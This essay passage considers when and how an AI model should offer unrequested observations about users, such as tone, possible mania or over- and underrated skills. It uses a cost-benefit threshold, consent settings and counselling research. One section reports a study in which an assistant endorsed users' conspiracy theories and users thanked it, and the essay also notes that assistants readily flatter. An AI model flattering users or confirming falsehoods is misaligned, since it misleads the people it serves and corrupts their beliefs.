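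Radiologists know from years of follow-up how often a spot of a given size turns out to be cancer, but nobody has comparable figures for how often messages sent at four in the morning are a sign of illness. A radiologist's report also usually goes to a doctor who knows the patient, whereas an assistant speaks directly to the user, who may be alone and frightened.

One way to help a user who may not see her own illness is to ask her, while she is well, whom to contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert, introduced in May 2026, for which an adult user nominates another adult, who has to accept. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message without any of the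 chat. But the alert covers only self-harm, so if Ruth had nominated her sister, a month of going without sleep and planning new companies would not trigger it.

### Describing a change without naming a disease

Ruth's assistant could say, "You're having a manic episode." Or it could say, "You've mentioned sleeping about three hours a night this week, which is unusual for you. I'd talk to a doctor, or to someone who knows you well, before sending this letter." If the assistant were no better than the detector in the table, its diagnosis would be wrong about six times in seven. Its description of her sleep would almost always be right, because it repeats what she said and compares it with her earlier messages.

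Ruth's symptoms could also have another cause, such as a new baby, a new medicine or an overactive thyroid, which a doctor can test for. Telling her she is manic would point her to one answer before anyone had examined her. The OpenAI rules of October 2025 make the same distinction for a user who feels dizzy on standing up. The model may explain that a drop in blood pressure is a common cause and say when to see a doctor, but it shouldn't simply tell the user they have orthostatic hypotension.

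People without medical training already get similar advice. For *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, two panels of experts agreed on 325 statements about how to help someone who may be developing psychosis, including how to approach the person, discuss concerns and encourage professional help. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a trial, and the guidelines are written for a helper who can see the person and return another day.

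If Ruth is manic, even gentle wording may not persuade her, because she may not think that three hours' sleep is a problem. That is a good reason for the assistant to suggest that she talk to someone who knows her, as well as to a doctor. Her sister can hear how fast Ruth is talking and ask her to wait a week before she resigns.

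## When should an assistant speak, and in what form?

Possible mania is an unusual case. Most of what an assistant could tell users about themselves is more like telling Ruth that her emails are curt, and a company needs a general policy for millions of such remarks.

### Five policies

The most cautious policy is to speak only when asked, because the user has then consented and can prepare herself for the answer. Harari and Amir also found that requested help felt less threatening in the workplace scenarios they tested. But this policy works worst for blind spots, because people don't ask about faults they don't suspect. A woman who thinks she is easygoing, for example, has little reason to ask about her temper.

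A company could instead let users choose in advance what the assistant may comment on. The choice counts as consent, and offering everyone the same menu reveals nothing about any one user. It also accommodates people's different preferences. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), some writers welcomed an AI's unrequested ideas. One felt that "my territory was invaded" just by seeing suggested themes, but appreciated its suggestions about phrasing. A single on-off switch would have served that writer badly. Harari and Amir suggest letting people mute an assistant and choose how much initiative it takes in different kinds of task.

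The main fault of this policy is that many people never open a settings menu, so they keep the company's default. Preferences also change. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites long-term research in which people's expectations of an assistant developed as they used it daily. A company could ask everyone again every six months.

Asking permission at the time gives the user a better-informed choice, because she knows which subject she is agreeing to discuss. This practice has long been part of motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing something, often their drinking or drug use. Counsellors commonly find out what the person already knows, ask permission, give the information and then ask for a reaction. UNC School of Medicine's *core motivational interviewing skill elicit provide elicit* (2025) explains that they start with what people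 know because telling them something familiar damages rapport.

If an assistant asks permission first, the question gives away part of the answer, as it does with the right not to know. Counsellors rarely have this problem. Centre CMI's *Ask-Tell-Ask* (2022), a handout for clinicians, suggests opening with "Is it ok if we talk about ... ?", but a man who walks into an alcohol clinic already expects to talk about drinking, while Ruth only wanted a shorter email.

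There is also little evidence that asking first makes unrequested help less threatening. Harari and Amir described an AI that either offered to help with a presentation, ending with "Would you like me to proceed?", or produced a draft without asking. The average threat ratings were 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, compared with 2.47 for requested help. However, the offer began "Hey, let me help you with this", and a more tactful question might have seemed less threatening.

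Counselling research doesn't settle the matter either. In *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) coded 29,673 remarks from 92 sessions with students about their drinking. The therapists so rarely asked permission before advising or raising a concern that the researchers couldn't analyse it. More than 200 randomised trials support motivational interviewing for substance use, according to SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors. But that evidence is for the whole method, of which asking permission is a small part.

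An assistant could ask "Do you want comments on tone as well?" about every email, including the friendly ones, so that the question wouldn't reveal that it had noticed a problem. Ruth would soon tire of this, and a setting would let her answer once.

Another policy is to volunteer observations only when the stakes are high. The assistant would leave people alone about trifles but speak up when they might otherwise lose a job or their savings. But mistakes also do more harm when the stakes are high. The company would also have to decide what counts as high stakes. No single harsh email is a disaster for Ruth, but ten years of them might keep her from being promoted.

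The boldest policy is to volunteer anything the assistant is confident about. This would catch small and gradual patterns that an assistant that speaks only when the stakes are high would miss. But models are often confident when they are wrong, and even when they are right, the user may already know or not want to hear it. Harari and Amir cite research by Diebel and colleagues in which unrequested support from an AI made people feel less competent, especially when the AI showed a lot of knowledge.

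### A decision rule

Stakes and confidence both matter, so it makes sense to combine them. Harari and Amir trace this idea to work by Horvitz in 1999, which held that a system's initiative should depend on its confidence, the user's goals and the cost of errors. A simple version for unrequested observations needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the observation is true and new to the user
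- *B*, the benefit if it is
- *H*, the harm if it is not
- *C*, the cost of intruding, which the user pays either way

Speaking is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and the cost of intruding:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives a threshold:

*p* > (*H* + *C*) / (*B* + *H*)

With *B* = 10, *H* = 8 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 9/18, or .50. If a mistake would do more harm, say *H* = 30, the threshold rises to 31/40, or .775. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. If the burden of intruding equals the benefit of a correct observation, the threshold reaches 1 and the assistant should keep quiet however sure it is. Ruth's habit of misspelling "separate" may be such a case.

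The rule also shows a weakness in the high-stakes policy. If the stakes are ten times higher, so that *B* = 100 and *H* = 80, while *C* stays at 1, the threshold falls only from .50 to .45. High stakes therefore justify a weak guess only when a correct remark would do far more good than a mistaken one would do harm, as with a suggestion to see a doctor.

One limit of the rule is that *H* covers two very different failures. An observation can be false, or it can be true but familiar, which usually does little harm. Earlier, counts like that of Ruth's harsh replies had a 95 per cent chance of being right, and half of the users given a correct one already knew it, so *p* is .475. That is below the threshold of .50, so the assistant should apparently say nothing, even though nearly all of its failures would be familiar truths. If familiar truths do no harm beyond the intrusion, the average harm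 of a failure drops from 8 to about 0.8 and the threshold drops to .16, well below *p*.

The same correction helps the remark "You are harsher than average" much less. Its *p* was .34, and about half of its failures would be false. The threshold is then .35, so the remark falls just short even under generous assumptions.

A more serious problem is that nobody has measured *B*, *H* or *C* for remarks about character. Errors in *p* matter too. If *H* is 30 and the assistant estimates *p* as .80 when it is really .60, it will speak, and each remark will do a net 7 units of harm on average.

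The rule also compares speaking now only with never speaking, though waiting for ten more replies might be better than either. How much an interruption bothers someone also depends on the moment. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* cites research on phone notifications that found people's receptiveness depended on what they were doing, who or what was interrupting them and how they had responded before. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey about AI tutors that step in unasked, students were less willing to accept such help if they found it annoying and more willing if they thought it could adapt to them.

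### Why consent is not just another cost

Raising *C* in the formula for users who have refused would not ensure that the assistant respects their refusal. Suppose Ruth has told the assistant to stick to grammar, and the company sets *C* at 20. With *B* = 10, the assistant would never speak. But with *B* = 100 and *H* = 8, the threshold is 28/108, or .26, so the assistant could override her refusal on a guess with about a one-in-four chance of being right.

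This treats her refusal as a prediction of how annoyed she will be, but she has decided what the assistant is there to discuss, and that decision counts even if the remark wouldn't annoy her. If Ruth instead says "Tell me every hunch you have and I'll sort them out", her consent lets the assistant offer observations that would otherwise fail the test.

Tsai's objection to unwanted reasons doesn't fit the formula either. Ruth could benefit from a remark and still be right to resent what it implied about her judgement, because the assistant can treat her paternalistically even when the remark helps her.

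A company should therefore deal with consent before it estimates anything. If a user has chosen a setting, the assistant should follow it, except perhaps when there are signs of serious illness, because illness can affect the user's decision to refuse. The rule applies to what the user's instructions leave open. If the user has never changed the settings, a cautious default would be to comment on the current email when its tone could cause trouble, and to mention longer patterns only when they bear on something important the user is about to do.

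### Would the user be grateful?

The research organisation Forethought offers a less mathematical test in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, draft guidance published in April 2026. Forethought calls its conclusions very tentative. The guidance covers advice on decisions, not remarks about character, but it also addresses when to raise something the user hasn't asked about.

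In the draft, the bar for speaking up is "proportionate to the stakes" and to how receptive the user is likely to be. The assistant should hold back if the user might find the point preachy or irrelevant. Before challenging how a user has framed a decision, it should consider whether they would thank it, "either now or in hindsight".

People are sometimes glad later of a remark that stung, so it is sensible to allow for hindsight. But they can also be grateful for a falsehood that persuaded them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Who's in Charge?*, an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that the assistant had endorsed. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and most showed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations,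 those in which people adopted false beliefs received more approval than average.

Other users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and ratings for this kind of conversation were well below average. The difference makes sense because someone whose message starts an argument soon knows that sending it was a mistake, while a false belief may never cause obvious trouble.

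Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed any that came later. Claude had also mostly confirmed what these users already suspected, and people are less likely to thank someone for false criticism. Still, suppose an assistant wrongly convinces Ruth that she is harsh. She softens emails that were already polite, her colleagues reply pleasantly, and she thanks the assistant for the criticism.

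The test can also fail in the other direction. A man who constantly interrupts people may deny it for the rest of his life, so he would never thank anyone for telling him. And since gratitude "now" is enough to pass the test, flattery passes easily.

A better question is whether the user would be glad of the remark if she knew all the relevant facts, including whether it was true. This question meets the objection, but the assistant then needs separate evidence that the remark is true. The question mainly helps estimate *B* and can't replace *p*.

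A user's receptiveness is a reasonable guide to how intrusive a comment would be, but it doesn't reliably show whether the user needs to hear it. For example, an assistant that goes quiet whenever a user gets defensive would tell Ruth less than it tells anyone else.

### How to word an observation

Suppose Ruth has agreed to comments on her tone and asks for a shorter reply to a colleague who has questioned her figures. A bad remark would be:

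> You get defensive when people challenge you, probably because you feel insecure at work. You should learn to listen, or your colleagues will stop trusting you.

After giving her the shortened email, the assistant could instead write:

> Separately, 18 of your 22 replies this year to people who contradicted you read as harsh to me, for example "I have already explained this", compared with 6 of your other 90 messages. I can show you all of them. I only see drafts, so you may soften them before sending, or your office may write this way. How does that fit with what you know? If you tell me I've got it wrong, I'll delete my note. I won't raise it again unless you ask.

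The better version describes what Ruth did without putting a label on her. SAMHSA warns counsellors about the "labeling trap" because words such as "alcoholic" can cause shame, and forcing a client to accept such a label usually causes conflict. Some evidence from AI products also supports plain description. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an AI started conversations about what filled a user's content feed, with remarks like "Your feed is 70% food" rather than "You should diversify". Users rated the acceptability of its initiative 5.61 out of 7 and felt about as much in control as when they started the conversation themselves.

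That design also waited before speaking and changed nothing without the user's agreement, so we can't credit its success to the wording alone. Telling someone their feed is full of recipes is also less personal than telling them they have a bad temper. But Harari and Amir cite a study by Ma and colleagues in which professionals strongly resisted AI systems that told them what to do and preferred analysis that left the decision to them. *Providing Information Respectfully*, a guide for clinicians, similarly advises against using the word "should".

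The quotation and the counts let Ruth check the claim, as the excerpts did for participants in Shang and colleagues' study. The offer to show every message lets her see whether the quotation is typical.

The assistant should hedge only the part of a claim it is unsure of. It can be precise about the number of messages, for example, and tentative about what they mean. A vague hedge such as "You can sometimes be a little sharp" is true of nearly everyone, so Ruth couldn't show that it was wrong. SAMHSA tells counsellors to treat their interpretation of what a client means as a best guess and to be open to being wrong. No study here tests whether this kind of hedging makes people judge an observation more accurately.

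Offering another explanation gives Ruth a way to disagree without defending herself. The explanation should be one the record doesn't rule out, because an invented excuse would only help her dismiss the evidence. Forethought suggests presenting a possible bias as something "anyone in your position might face". This framing is kind, and many biases are that common, but it would mislead Ruth if most people in her position don't write as she does.

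Asking Ruth how the remark fits with what she knows invites her to correct it. In the counselling sessions that Apodaca and colleagues studied, clients were more likely to talk about changing their drinking, and about not changing it, right after an open question. They were less likely to do either after the therapist gave information. So a fact followed by a question may get more of a response than the fact alone, though the study didn't test whether anyone drank less as a result. If Ruth disagrees, the assistant should drop the subject. SAMHSA warns that a client who has to argue with a counsellor will predictably take the opposite side.

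In the same study, affirming a client's strengths or efforts was the only therapist behaviour followed by both more talk of change and less talk against it. After an affirmation, clients talked of change 40 per cent of the time and against it 5 per cent of the time. But therapists may have affirmed clients who were already moving towards change, so the result doesn't establish that praise helps. Because assistants flatter people so readily, a fact such as "Only 6 of your other 90 messages did" is a safer form of encouragement than a compliment.

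The words "one separate thing" also matter because they show that the assistant has left the task Ruth set. Forethought recommends a similar phrase for points that don't answer the user's question. Stephen Rollnick, a founder of motivational interviewing, says in Psychwire's *understanding motivational interviewing* that he wouldn't feel the need to disguise advice. He would work hard to engage the person, ask permission and then emphasise that the choice is theirs.

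An assistant that promises to mention a pattern once and then delete its note can't delete everything, or it may find the pattern again next month and raise it as if for the first time. The least intrusive thing to keep is an instruction such as "Don't comment on tone", which doesn't describe Ruth. The deletion should also stop the old inference from influencing later replies, so that the assistant doesn't stop mentioning her temper but still write to her as though she were touchy.

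### Three other users

Ruth's harshness is a fault with moderate stakes. Three other cases test the policies in different ways. Daniel, an accountant, wants help with a resignation letter so he can build websites for a living. He thinks he is good at it, but 26 of the 30 sites he has brought to the assistant didn't work until it fixed them. Amina, a nurse, often says she can't write, yet the assistant has hardly had to change her last 30 patient leaflets. Mark calls the assistant a useless idiot whenever its code fails.

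| Policy | Ruth's harsh replies | Daniel's overrated skill | Amina's underrated skill | Mark's insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when asked | Silent | Writes the letter | Silent | Silent |
| User's setting | Speaks if she allows comments on tone | Speaks if he allows comments on skills | Speaks if the setting covers strengths | Speaks if he allows comments on tone |
| Ask permission | Reveals that there is a problem | Fits naturally, since he has raised the decision | Makes her expect criticism | Sounds offended |
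| High stakes | Usually silent | Speaks | Silent, unless she is about to turn down an opportunity | Silent |
| Whenever confident | Gives the count | Speaks | Speaks | Tells him what he already knows |

Daniel's case is the strongest one for speaking without being asked. He could lose his income, and websites that don't load are much better evidence than an impression of someone's tone. The assistant has also helped create his false belief by repairing the sites. But he may bring the assistant only the sites that break, in which case the 26 failures are weak evidence about the rest of his work.

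Forethought's draft includes a similar example, in which a product manager wants to leave a bank and perhaps start a company. In the preferred reply, the assistant asks why the manager wants to leave, and later cautions that founders can find their work monotonous too. The assistant never has to judge whether the manager would be a good founder, which is the difficult part of Daniel's case.

The assistant can make that part easier by suggesting a test. It could tell him about the 26 sites, admit that it may have seen only the difficult ones, and ask whether, before he resigns, he could build a site for a paying client without its help. If he is a good developer, he loses a few weekends. Suppose telling him outright that he isn't ready has *B* = 100 and *H* = 80, which puts the threshold at .45. Suggesting the test might lower *B* to 80, because he may ignore it, and *H* to 5. The threshold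 then falls to .07, so a change of wording can matter more than a large gain in accuracy.

A mistake would probably do less harm in Amina's case. If *H* is 3 and the other values are the same as in the first example, the threshold is .31. False praise could still harm her, since she might pay for a writing course or apply for a job because of it. Assistants also lean towards praise, so the assistant should give less weight to its own good opinion and tell her what it counted: "I changed fewer than five words in 26 of your last 30 leaflets." A company that offered a setting only for criticism would miss cases like hers and give its users a one-sided account of themselves.

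Mark knows what he typed, so the assistant would almost certainly not be telling him anything new by pointing it out. He may not know whether he treats people the same way, but the assistant has no evidence of that. Many people who swear at a printer are polite to their colleagues. "You're rude to me, so you're probably rude to your colleagues" would be a guess about his character that sounds like a complaint. The assistant should find out what went wrong with the code. If Mark later asks why his colleagues find him abrupt, it can mention the insults and add that how he treats software is weak evidence of how he treats colleagues.
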